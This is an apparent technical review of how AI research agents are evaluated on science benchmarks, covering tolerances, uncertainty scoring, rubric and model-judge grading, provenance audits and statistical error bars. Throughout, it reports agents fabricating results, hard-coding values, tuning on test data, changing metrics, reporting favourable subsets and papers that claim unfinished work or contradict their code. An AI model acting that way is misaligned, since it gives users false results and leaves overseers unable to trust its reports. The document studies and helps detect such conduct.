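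The audit covered 364 runs, about twice the 180 in the main comparison. It labelled 87% "passed", meaning that the numbers came from a real attempt at simulation and analysis. It labelled 6% "failed" because they contained no usable result, and 6% "fabricated" because their numbers did not come from a complete calculation. Haiku 4.5 produced most of the fabrications. Some runs had made-up counts written directly into the code, and others drew events from an invented formula instead of simulating them. In some cases, an agent selected no events and used the published counts instead.

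A run labeled "passed" can still have an inaccurate result. In one run, Opus 4.7 found that the detector simulation treated an invisible particle as visible. It corrected the mistake, but the new simulation did not finish in time, so it submitted counts from the faulty one. The run still passed the audit because the numbers came from a genuine calculation.

Faroughy and colleagues leave fabricated runs out of the averages. This keeps invented numbers from earning credit, but it can inflate the score of an agent that fabricates results only when a task is going badly. For a pass rate, it's better to count a fabrication as a failure, since a user would have received a false result presented as real.

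### Setting a tolerance

A sound tolerance starts from how much correct solutions differ from one another, and part of that difference is random. Menzo and colleagues measured the random part for a task in which agents predict how many decays of a new particle a distant detector would record. They ran their reference simulation twice, with two million events each time, and the peak counts differed by 0.6% on average. For Gaussian noise, the standard deviation of the difference is √(π/2) (about 1.25) times this average, or 0.8%.

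An agent may simulate fewer events than the reference did, so its result will be noisier. If the reference used n_ref events and the agent used n, the expected standard deviation is

σ(n) = σ(n_ref) · √( (1 + n_ref/n) / 2 )

With 200,000 events, the standard deviation is 0.8% × √5.5, or about 1.8%. Three standard deviations are a little over 5%, so a correct solution should almost always fall inside that range. Random noise can't explain an answer that is 20% off.

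Correct solutions also differ because experts make different reasonable choices, and running the same program twice doesn't measure this variation. In the muon experiment, Olsen's two treatments of the background gave lifetimes 0.21 µs apart from the same data. To find a fair tolerance, an evaluator can ask several experts to solve the task without seeing the reference or one another's work, and then to discuss which solutions are acceptable. The tolerance should be wide enough to include all the acceptable solutions. On Collider-Bench, this would give each task its own limit instead of one limit taken from the worst case. This method is expensive, and three or four solutions still give only a rough idea of the spread.

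Correct answers fail if the tolerance is too tight, as some did on CORE-Bench, a benchmark of reproducing published results, and wrong answers pass if it is too loose. An evaluator should fix the tolerance before seeing the agents' results and publish each result's distance from the reference, so that others can try different tolerances.

Some evaluators don't rely on a single pass-or-fail cutoff. *Reward-Driven Collider Physics Challenges for Self-Improving Agentic AI via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for continuous scores in open-ended research, because two correct analyses can differ greatly in sensitivity and precision. Menzo and colleagues award points in steps in one set of tasks. In one example, the correct decay rate is 23.46 GeV, and an agent earns 0.04 points for an answer within a factor of about three, another 0.06 for one within 10%, and another 0.08 for one within 1%.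 An agent that used the formula for a closely related interaction would get 32.0 GeV and earn only the 0.04. A separate check of the formula, worth 0.14 points, would show where it went wrong.

Combining several measures into one score makes the result depend on their weights. Menzo and colleagues found that extra physics tools raised the average score of all four agents they tested on the detector task. But when they counted only the two boundaries of the region where the detector could find the particle, GPT-5.6 did slightly better without the tools (0.836 compared with 0.808). They could check this without repeating any runs because they had kept the separate scores.

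If the reference is wrong, the score is unreliable whatever the tolerance. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) describes an audit in which physicists at Yale regraded leading physics benchmarks. They found broken evaluations and concluded that frontier models were close to the maximum on benchmarks where their published scores looked low. An evaluator should therefore check the reference whenever several strong agents agree on a different answer.

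### Scoring the uncertainty

Where an agent reports an uncertainty, the score should reward it for being both small and honest. Novák and colleagues do this with a penalty for each measurement:

Δ = ln(σ/σ_ref) + ½(z² − 1)

Here σ is the agent's uncertainty, σ_ref is the expert's and z is the pull. The logarithm penalizes an uncertainty larger than the expert's, and the pull penalizes an error that is large relative to the agent's uncertainty. On average, an agent gets the lowest penalty by reporting its true uncertainty. The score relative to the expert is e^(−2Δ), so an agent with accurate uncertainties √2 times larger than the expert's gets 50%, which corresponds to the precision the expert would reach with half the data.

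In the lifetime task, suppose the true value is 2.60 µs and the expert's uncertainty is 0.10 µs:

| Answer (µs) | Pull | Penalty Δ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.55 ± 0.15 | −0.3 | −0.04 | 108% |
| 2.2 ± 1.0 | −0.4 | 1.88 | 2% |
| 2.197 ± 0.10 | −4.0 | 7.62 | Almost 0 |

The vague answer of 2.2 ± 1.0 µs now gets almost no credit. The 108% score is partly luck, because a correct analysis typically gives a result about one standard deviation from the true value, and this result was only a third of a standard deviation away.

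### Testing at hidden values

Luck matters less if the evaluator runs the agent's program on many data sets with different true values. Novák and colleagues have each agent develop its analysis on one public data set. They then freeze the program and run it on data sets the agent has never seen, 40 of them for the Higgs mass task. The true mass and the simulated detector's response both change between data sets, so a program fitted too closely to the public data will give biased answers.

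Seven kinds of faulty analysis were simulated to test how many data sets are needed to tell them apart from an expert's analysis. One always reports a Higgs mass of 125 GeV. On a single data set where 125 GeV is the true value, it scores higher than the expert's analysis, which has to measure the mass and so has a small error. Across random true values, a faulty analysis beat the expert's up to 35% of the time on one data set, about 3% or less on ten, and less than 0.5% on twenty.

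More data sets also reveal small biases. If an analysis is always too high by half a standard deviation, no single result looks suspicious. Averaged over 40 equally precise data sets, the same bias is √40 × 0.5, or about 3.2, standard deviations of the mean. Novák and colleagues add a penalty for this shared error.

They also submitted deliberately flawed programs to the real Higgs mass task. One that reported a memorized value scored less than 1% of the expert's score, and one that skipped detector calibration scored 4%. But a program that reported uncertainties three times too large still scored 88%. This is probably because the scorer recalculates the uncertainty from the agent's statistical model, so the inflated number has little effect on the score. Recalculating protects against misreporting, but it makes the score a weaker measure of whether a reader could trust the report.

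Menzo and colleagues grade formulas on pseudo-randomly chosen test inputs, so an agent can't pass by adjusting its formula to fit one known number. A program can still be wrong even if it agrees with the reference on everything the evaluator checks. In one research project, an unphysical correction passed every test.

Collider-Bench can't easily use hidden values because its reference counts come from published papers, which anyone can look up and which cover only particular particles and masses. An evaluator could change the mass and have a physicist calculate new counts, but the reference would then include any mistakes in that calculation. Simulated data would avoid this problem, but the agent would no longer have to reproduce a real published result from an incomplete paper, which is the main difficulty Collider-Bench tests.

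## Grading open-ended work and auditing how it was done

A program can compare a lifetime or a histogram with a reference result, but a full research report also contains choices of method, an argument and conclusions. A new question has no reference result. Evaluators grade such work with a rubric, a written list of criteria, and they usually have a language model apply it because experts are slow and expensive. The model judge can make mistakes. It can also give good marks to a well-written report of work the agent never did, so a sound evaluation also includes an audit of the work itself.

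### Weighted criteria

A rubric often has the form of a tree. The evaluator splits the task into parts, and splits those again until each end point is a question a grader can answer with yes or no. Every item gets a weight wᵢ, and the score of a part is the weighted average of the scores sᵢ beneath it:

S = Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

A rubric for a report on the muon-like particle might look like this:

| Part (weight) | Criterion (weight within the part) |
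|---|---|
| Method (5) | The fit includes a background (3) |
| Method (5) | The uncertainty comes from the fit (2) |
| Result (3) | The lifetime is within the tolerance (1) |
| Report (2) | The method described matches the code (1) |
| Report (2) | A plot shows the data and the fit (1) |

Suppose an agent leaves out the background, gets the wrong lifetime and does everything else well. It earns 2/5 for the method, nothing for the result and full marks for the report, for a total of (5 × 0.4 + 3 × 0 + 2 × 1)/10 = 40%.

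PaperBench (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses such trees to grade agents on replicating 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The team wrote the rubrics with the papers' authors. The rubrics contain 8,316 yes-or-no criteria, far too many for experts to grade on every run, so a model does the grading. The team tested candidate judges on submissions that people had already graded, and the best reached an F1 score of 0.83, which combines the share of its passes that were right with the share of correct work that it passed. The top agent at the time scored 21% on the benchmark, but that is a poor guide to how current agents would do. The rubric format is still in use, and *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adopted it for the much harder case of research that nobody has done yet.

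A percentage on a rubric also needs a point of comparison. *ResearchClawBench* (2026) takes 40 tasks from published papers, hides the papers from the agents, and sets the scale so that 50 points means evidence as good as the paper's. In one task, the agent uses black-hole data to set limits on a hypothetical low-mass particle. The rubric gives a weight of 0.20 to reading in and summarizing the data correctly, and 0.30 to calculating which particle masses the data exclude. The best agent, Claude Code, averaged 21.5 points across the benchmark. Taking the highest score from any agent on each task raises the average only to 24.6, so the other agents did little to make up for Claude Code's weaknesses.

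Averaging rubric scores can give a high grade to research with a disqualifying fault. In the muon rubric, an agent that describes one method and uses another still gets 90%, although a journal editor who found this out would reject the paper, however good the plot.

### Into the Unknown

Lee and colleagues avoid this by treating the criteria as necessary conditions. They asked ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers. As far as the scientists knew, nobody had published these follow-ups, and they stated what each would have to achieve to count as a success. The resulting 15 problems come from fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. One is to find a way of choosing measurements that reconstructs test functions faster than two existing methods. About half are more exploratory, such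 as finding how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. In these, the agent has to decide what experiment would answer the question.

Claude Opus 5 drafted the task descriptions and rubrics, and the scientists then made 112 edits. The agents could read all the conditions in the task description, so they did not have to guess what the graders wanted.

Nine agents each wrote a paper on every problem, for a total of 135 papers. They had the original paper with its code and data, web access, ample computing power and no time limit. When an agent stopped, the evaluators restarted it and had it check whether its work was complete, for up to five rounds. GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex, then graded each submission four times. A submission passed a criterion if it met it in at least three of the four gradings.

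A valid submission had to meet three conditions. Integrity means that the paper gives a true account of the work. Completeness means that it comes with all the required files and records. Sufficiency means that it meets the scientist's conditions for success. No submission met all three, and 114 of the 135 failed on integrity:

| Model | Integrity criteria passed | Papers passing integrity | Other criteria passed |
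|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 11 of 15 | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 4 of 15 | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 6 of 15 | 74.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 0 of 15 | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 0 of 15 | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 0 of 15 | 51.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 0 of 15 | 66.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 0 of 15 | 52.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 0 of 15 | 44.3% |

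The all-or-nothing rule accounts for part of this. Each paper had about 18 integrity criteria, and an agent with an independent 90% chance of passing each one would pass all 18 only 15% of the time. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the integrity criteria, GPT-6 Astra passed on 13 papers and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on nine each, but the other six agents still passed on none.

Incomplete records also lowered scores. Only one submission was complete, and 128 had inadequate files or records, for example in the dated plan or the logs of each repeated run. The scientific results also missed the scientist's targets in 83 submissions. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with four papers that met at least 90% of the conditions for success.

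The integrity check counted several kinds of fault, and a paper could have more than one. In 90 submissions the paper did not match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the paper claimed work that the agent had not completed. Fifteen misreported the baseline method's results, and only two presented hard-coded values as calculated results. The check also covered misleading comparisons and the use of test data during development.

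Lee and colleagues call the 114 failing submissions "not honest", which is too strong for many of them. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined the judge's verdicts criterion by criterion. In typical failures, a submission reported 400 rounds of training when the logs show 320, or ten repeats when the agent ran nine. Readers need to know about such errors, but they differ from inventing an experiment.

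Many errors came from agents checking their own work badly. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs and found poor self-checking in 58. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four out of the launch program. It then built its completeness check from that program's list, so the check showed 41 of 41 experimental runs complete, and the agent relied on that result in every later review.

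### Testing the judge

These results depend on GPT-6 Astra's verdicts. To validate a model judge, an evaluator has experts grade a sample of the same work without seeing the judge's verdicts, and then compares the two. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of verdicts that match. It can be misleading when most work fails, because two careless graders who fail nearly everything will agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

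κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader passes work. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The same calculation works for two model judges. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions, with these verdicts on integrity:

| | GPT-6 Astra: pass | GPT-6 Astra: fail | Total |
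|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5: pass | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5: fail | 1 | 17 | 18 |
| Total | 6 | 24 | 30 |

The judges agreed on 5 + 17 = 22 of the 30 papers, so pₒ = 22/30 = 0.73. By chance, both would pass a paper with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 and both would fail it with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so pₑ = 0.56. Kappa is then (0.73 − 0.56)/0.44, or about 0.39. Most of the 73% agreement could have arisen by chance because both judges failed most papers.

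As a judge, Claude Opus 5.5 passed twice as many papers as GPT-6 Astra did, so the pass rates depend heavily on the judge. The ranking of the agents seems to depend less on the judge. GPT-6 Astra graded its own papers among others, and a judge may favour work like its own, but both judges found the fewest faults in the OpenAI agents' papers and the most in the open-weight models' papers. Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, though with only 30 papers the difference could be chance.

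Two model judges can't show which of them is right. For that, Lee and colleagues gave scientists three anonymous AI-written follow-ups to their own papers and compared their comments with the judge's verdicts:

| Comments about | Number | Covered by the rubric | Judge agreed, where covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper met its goal | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| Weaknesses a reviewer would raise | 133 | 94% | 83% |
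| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 75% | 64% |

The judge therefore matched only about half of the experts' comments on quality (0.75 × 0.64 = 0.48). In one case, a scientist objected that a paper summarized earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. The judge found detailed comparisons with earlier methods and rated the discussion as substantive.

The perfect score in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because the sample contained no valid papers. Lee and colleagues used the experts' criticisms as the standard and measured how often the judge noticed the same faults. Their test doesn't measure how often the judge finds fault with good work, so a judge that failed every paper would also do well.

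Consistency is easier to measure, but it is weaker evidence that a judge grades correctly, because the judge can repeat the same mistake each time. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade in all four gradings for 86.5% of 52 submissions, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5.

Model judges also have biases that an evaluator can test for directly. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) pairs experiment proposals reconstructed from published papers with versions that contain one methodological flaw. The judge must pick the sound version whichever comes first, and Claude Opus 5 did so 77.9% of the time. Some of the errors may come from flaws in the test, since an estimated 14% of its items are invalid. But the models often chose differently when the order changed, and they tended to prefer flawed designs that looked more specific, transparent or conventional, which are qualities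 a fluent writer can give to a bad experiment. An evaluator who compares two pieces of work should therefore at least run the judge in both orders and count a preference only if it is the same both times.

Judging which research is worth doing is harder still. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. The researchers scored the proposals, talked through their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the labels the researchers felt strongly confident about, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that an experienced researcher would match these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time.

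With 92 pairs, random guessing would typically score within about five percentage points of 50%, so a score of 60% is only modest evidence of beating chance. The gap to the human figure is larger, at 17 points. Experts also had a clear view on these pairs, and the choices in an ordinary grant round are probably harder. For now, a model judge is much better suited to checking whether a report meets a stated condition than to deciding whether the research was a good idea.

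### A provenance audit, step by step

Even a perfect judge of reports can't tell from the text alone whether the agent did the work. A provenance audit checks this against the agent's files. An audit of the muon report, which gives a lifetime of 2.55 ± 0.15 µs, would go as follows.

1. Save the full log, the code and every file the agent wrote in a place the agent can't change.
2. Write down what the task required: the correct measure of success, the data the agent could use and what counts as a fair comparison.
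3. Read the log from beginning to end. Note the agent's reasons for each step, including any it later reversed, such as a fit it dropped because it disliked the answer.
4. Compare the code with the report. If the report describes a fit with a background, the script that produced 2.55 µs should contain one. An agent may have edited the script since, so check the version that ran.
5. Follow the intermediate files from the raw counts to the result, and check that each step used the output of the one before.
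6. Run the program again in a clean environment, preferably on new data. If the true lifetime changes and the answer stays at 2.55 µs, the agent has hard-coded it.
7. Trace every number in the report to the output that produced it.

*Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AGENT4SCI, a set of 20 scientific machine-learning benchmarks. An agent gets a published model with its code and data, and has 12 hours and eight powerful processors to improve the model's score. In a pilot with 12 tasks, the agents worked in the original code repositories and reported their own results, and they gamed the evaluation on five of the tasks. Some reported results only for a favourable part of the test data or used the test data to tune the model. Others changed the metric or hard-coded the outputs.

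The researchers then rebuilt the tasks so that the agent had no access to the test data. A second agent runs the finished model on that data, and a third audits the logs and files. Claude Opus 4.6 fills both roles by default. Its auditing instructions cover steps 2 to 4 above and require it to quote the agent's reasoning and the relevant code for each finding. In the main experiments, the auditor flagged no misconduct in any run. The rebuilt tasks also removed most opportunities to cheat, so this result doesn't mean the agents had become more honest.

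The logs also showed how the agents achieved their gains. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, improved on the published models by 10.4% on average, mostly through routine engineering such as adjusting training settings or swapping in a larger model. Its notes repeatedly described a standard way of lowering the learning rate as a creative breakthrough, an overstatement that a score alone would not reveal. Zhong and colleagues drew on the logs to write extra instructions on finding ideas and managing experiments, which raised the average gain to 20.1%.

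The last step, tracing the numbers, is slow by hand, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program for it. It first searches the agent's result files for each number in the paper. A match proves little, because a large project contains so many numbers. In one submission, a reported result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, and the best match was a configuration setting. The program therefore also compares the words around the number in the paper, C, with the words that label the stored value, E:

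s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| · √|C|)

The numerator counts the words C and E share, and |C ∪ E| counts the distinct words in the two combined. Suppose the words around 2.55 are "muon", "lifetime", "fit" and "microseconds", and the file labels the value "fit lifetime". They share two words out of four, so s = 2/(√4 × √4) = 0.5, above the program's threshold of 0.12. As a last safeguard, the program repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers, such as 2.53 and 2.57, and certifies 2.55 only if none of them scores as high.

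### Missed problems and false accusations

Few evaluators have measured how often their audits are wrong. Zhong and colleagues gave the five pilot runs with known cheating to auditors from three model families, and all three caught every case. This is encouraging, but the cheating was blatant and five cases are few. An auditor that misses 45% of such cases would still catch all five about 5% of the time. All three auditors also checked 40 of the main runs and again flagged none, and people who reviewed 15 of the main audit reports agreed with every verdict. False accusations therefore seem rare in this setting. Zhong and colleagues say they can't rule out subtler problems, such as an agent interpreting the task to suit its result.

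Alfaqeeh and colleagues provide error rates for individual numbers. Human annotators traced 211 reported results from the *Into the Unknown* papers and found support for 158 of them. The table shows how three automatic methods did on the same results:

| Method | Unsupported numbers accepted | Supported numbers not confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the value anywhere | 94% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, given the closest matches | 36% | 5% |
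| The tracing program | 13% | 51% |

The simple search accepts almost everything because most unsupported numbers appear somewhere in the agent's files. Of the 53 unsupported numbers that the annotators found, 47 belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. One paper reported a standard deviation as an error rate, and another reported the baseline's result as the new method's. The other six had no source in the files, though some may have come from earlier papers or from calculations that the agent didn't save.

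The tracing program makes the opposite mistake. Of the 126 numbers it failed to confirm, 80 were properly supported, so treating unconfirmed numbers as false would be wrong 63% of the time. The program works best for confirming numbers, with people checking the rest. When it and Claude Opus 5.5 both accepted a number, they were right in 51 of 52 cases in a test on claims not used to tune the program.

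The rate of false accusations in the integrity verdicts on whole papers is unknown. Claude Opus 5.5 passed seven of the 24 papers that GPT-6 Astra had failed, and no expert has determined which model was right. The judge may also miss many problems, because it checks only two or three number-tracing criteria per paper. GPT-6 Astra rated the papers of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol about equally on integrity, but the tracing program confirmed 63% of the numbers in Sol's papers and only 14% of those in Opus 5.5's. One possible explanation is that Opus 5.5 gets its headline results right but is careless with other numbers.

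A number can also pass the audit and still mislead. It may come from a badly designed experiment, or the agent may have run many analyses and reported only the favourable ones. Such selective reporting seems to be more common than fabrication. A model auditor labelled 6% of runs on Collider-Bench as fabricated. The research system in *OmniScientist* (2026) checks drafts automatically, and in 36 runs it rejected only one claim for citing a number with no source. About two thirds of its rejections concerned the choice of results, typically because a draft treated a statistically insignificant analysis as a finding.

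To catch selection, an auditor needs to know what the agent planned before it saw the results. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) describes ReplicatorBench, which gives agents published studies from the social and behavioural sciences to replicate with new data. The agent has to register a plan, carry out the analysis and interpret the result, and part of its grade depends on whether it kept to the plan. Some of the studies do not replicate, so an agent can't do well by confirming every claim.

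## Repeated runs, error bars and sample size

An agent's score depends partly on chance, even when the scorer and the audit are sound. If an evaluator repeated a test, the agent would fail some tasks it had solved and solve some it had failed. A different set of tasks would also change its score. Evaluators need to know how large these changes are before they can tell whether a gap between two agents reflects a real difference.

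### Two sources of chance

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. Suppose an agent attempts n tasks K times each. The variance of its average score (the square of its typical error) is then

Var = (V_task + V_run/K)/n

V_task measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty for this agent, and V_run measures how much the result on a single task varies from run to run. Repeating runs shrinks only the V_run term. Adding tasks shrinks both terms, so running 70 tasks once each gives a more precise estimate of the agent's performance than running 10 tasks seven times each.

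*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured the variation between repeats with 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. One agent averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between repeats of the whole benchmark. The total error of one repeat, including the error from the choice of tasks, is about 2.1 points. Averaging ten repeats lowers it to about 1.6 points, but no number of repeats can bring it below 1.5, because the error from the choice of tasks remains.

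Turning off the deliberate randomness in a model's output doesn't make its runs identical. Two runs with this setting began with the same 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the model went straight to one file and put its fix in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

Runs can vary even more on scientific work. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which covers four tasks, including estimating the redshift of galaxies, 42% of tested configurations finished in some runs but not others. On one set of 23 medical tasks in *MedicalHarness*, scores from repeated runs of the same agent had a standard deviation of up to 12 points. Rankings can still stay the same when the gaps between agents are large. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), the top agent's score ranged from 33% to 40% over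 three rounds, but it came first every time, and only agents with similar scores changed places.

Whether the choice of tasks counts as a source of error depends on the claim. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls performance on these particular tasks "benchmark accuracy" and performance on tasks like them "generalized accuracy". Only variation between runs adds error to benchmark accuracy, while the choice of tasks also adds error to generalized accuracy. Most readers of a science benchmark care about generalized accuracy, since they want to use the agent on their own research.

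### Error bars for a pass rate

If an agent attempts n independent tasks once each and passes a share p of them, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

An approximate 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

On Terminal-Bench-Science, each agent attempted the 70 tasks three times, for a total of 210 attempts. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 63 (30.0%) and GPT-5.6 Sol on 47 (22.4%). Snorkel AI lists these scores with margins of ±3.2 and ±2.9 percentage points, which match the binomial standard error for n = 210. Each ± is therefore one standard error, and a 95% interval would be about twice as wide.

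Using n = 210 also assumes that three attempts at one task are as informative as attempts at three different tasks. If an agent always solved a task or always failed it, the second and third attempts would add nothing, and n would be 70. The true error for tasks like these lies between the two cases:

| Attempts at the same task | Error on 30.0% | Error on 22.4% | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
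| Independent | 3.2 | 2.9 | 7.6 ± 8.4 |
| Always the same result | 5.5 | 5.0 | 7.6 ± 14.5 |

The standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which assumes the two scores are independent. Both intervals include zero, so these totals don't show that Opus 5 is better than Sol at this kind of work. They do show that GPT-6 Astra, at 68.1%, is better than Opus 5, because that gap is 38 ± 15 points even in the worse case.

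### Comparing agents on the same tasks

The unpaired calculation wastes information, because both agents attempted the same tasks. If they find the same tasks hard, an unlucky choice of tasks lowers both scores and mostly cancels out of the difference. A paired comparison takes the difference dᵢ between the two agents' pass rates on each task and calculates

SE_paired = √( Σᵢ (dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

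where d̄ is the average difference.

Suppose two agents attempt 70 tasks once each, and one solves 21 and the other 16. The unpaired standard error of the difference is 7.4 percentage points. If the weaker agent solved only tasks that the stronger one also solved, their results differ on five tasks, and the paired standard error is 3.1 points. If both agents solved the same eight tasks, the stronger one solved 13 that the weaker one missed and the weaker one solved eight that the stronger one missed, and the paired standard error is 6.5 points. The totals are the same in both cases, so an evaluator needs the results for each task to know which paired error applies. Even the first case is weak evidence that one agent is better, because if they were equally good, five disagreements would all favour the same agent about one time in 16.

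For Terminal-Bench-Science, task-level results would also show how often the three attempts at a task agreed, and therefore where the error lies between the two rows of the table. Evaluators should routinely publish task-level results, because doing so takes almost no effort and lets anyone compare a new agent with an old one without rerunning the old one.

### Tasks from the same paper

Tasks can also be related to one another. If three tasks use the same paper's data, an agent that misreads the file format may fail all three. Miller corrects for this by adding up how far related tasks' scores rise and fall together. When every group has m tasks and the correlation within a group is ρ, the correction multiplies the standard error by approximately

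√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Miller found that the standard error on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points after accounting for questions that share a passage. Science benchmarks have smaller groups of related tasks, but far fewer tasks overall. ScienceAgentBench draws 102 tasks from 44 papers, or about 2.3 per paper. If results on tasks from the same paper had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error on its 32.4% score would rise from 4.6 to 6.0 points. Collider-Bench's ten tasks come from only four searches, so in the worst case they provide only as much information as four independent tasks.

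### One success in k runs, or all k

Evaluators summarize repeated runs in two ways. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent succeeded in c of m runs on a task, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The benchmark score is the average over tasks.

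If every run has an independent 30% chance of success, then pass@3 is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, and pass^3 is 0.3³, or about 3%. The gap between the two is smaller for real agents because some tasks are much easier than others. For the agent that averaged 34.4%, the same calculation gives a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of 0.5%, but Bjarnason and colleagues measured 52.9% and 15.5%. The agent solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, so retrying helped less than you would expect from its average.

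Pass@k is the right measure when something can reliably pick out the successful run. A proof checker can do this, so one correct proof in ten attempts is as good as ten. In the muon task, a researcher who gets 2.55, 3.4 and 2.9 µs from three runs has no such way to tell which is right. For research where a wrong result is hard to spot, pass^k is more useful, and a high pass@k can be misleading. Even if the runs agreed, they could all be wrong, since all three may leave out the background.

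In some data-analysis tasks, researchers can pick the best of several finished runs, but only after checking them for rule-breaking. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts which US flights will leave late. Using a labelled validation set to pick the best of three runs raised the typical ROC-AUC by 0.008, nearly as much as switching to a larger model (0.009). They first had to reject the runs that broke the rules on using data, which were only ten of 312 but included the seven highest scores.

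### How many tasks are enough

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects a difference that really exists. Evaluators usually aim for 80% power, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. In a paired comparison with K runs per task, Miller's formula for the number of tasks is then

n = 7.85 × (W + R/K)/δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect, W is the variance across tasks of the true difference between the agents, and R is the sum of their run-to-run variances.

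Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, supplies realistic values from comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models. With one run each, W + R is usually close to p(1 − p), or 0.21 for an agent that scores 30%. On a set of mathematics problems, the choice of problems typically contributed less than a fifth of this variance. Taking one fifth gives the following requirements:

| Runs per task | Tasks needed to detect 5 points | Smallest gap 70 tasks can detect |
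|---|---|---|
| 1 | 660 | 15 points |
| 3 | 310 | 10 points |
| 10 | 185 | 8 points |
| Unlimited | 130 | 7 points |

Repeating runs helps a lot here because pairing has already removed much of the effect of task difficulty. But the one-fifth share may not hold for research tasks. If two agents have very different strengths, W is larger and repeats help less.

Few science benchmarks come near these numbers, mainly because tasks take so much expert time to write. Each CritPt problem took 40 hours of expert work, and at that rate, going from 70 tasks to 310 would take 9,600 hours. Running the tasks would cost much less than writing them. Claude Opus 5 cost about $33 per attempt on Terminal-Bench-Science, so three attempts at each of 310 tasks would cost around $31,000.

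A benchmark of 70 tasks can therefore show large gains between generations of agents, but it usually can't rank close competitors. Scores for single fields are even less reliable. In the Earth sciences, Snorkel AI reports 45.8% for Opus 5 and 37.5% for Claude Fable 5.1, which is 11 and nine successes, each from 24 attempts at eight tasks. When an agent scores zero, the standard-error formula gives an error of zero, even though the agent's true success rate is still uncertain. GPT-5.6 Luna solved none of these eight tasks. If all 24 attempts were independent, an agent with a true success rate of 12% would do the same one time in 20. If attempts at the same task always had the same outcome, so would an agent with a true rate of 31%.

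Choosing tasks well can reduce the number a benchmark needs. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, simulated a test on SWE-bench Verified that picks each task to match the agent's estimated ability. After 25 tasks, the ability estimates correlated at 0.98 with those from all 500. But the method requires an estimate of each task's difficulty, which Bulut derived from 166 earlier submissions. Those submissions scored from 0.4% to 79%, and a short test can rank agents across such a wide range and still fail to distinguish two that are five points apart.

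If a research group only wants to know which agent is best at one task of its own, only run-to-run variation matters, but it can be large. On the flight task, the typical standard deviation (SD) between runs of the same agent was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst agents' averages. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two agents using the same model with three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate the number of runs needed per agent as 16 × SD²/gap², which gives 39 to 113 runs for the differences they saw between agents using the same model.

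### Reporting the best of many

All these error bars are valid only if the evaluator chose the agent before seeing its score. Suppose a team tries ten versions of its harness, running each once on the same 70 tasks, and every version has a true pass rate of 30%. Under Wang's rule, the best of the ten will score about 36% on average, and the best of three would score about 33%. The team could therefore report a gain that is due only to chance, even if it describes the winning version accurately.

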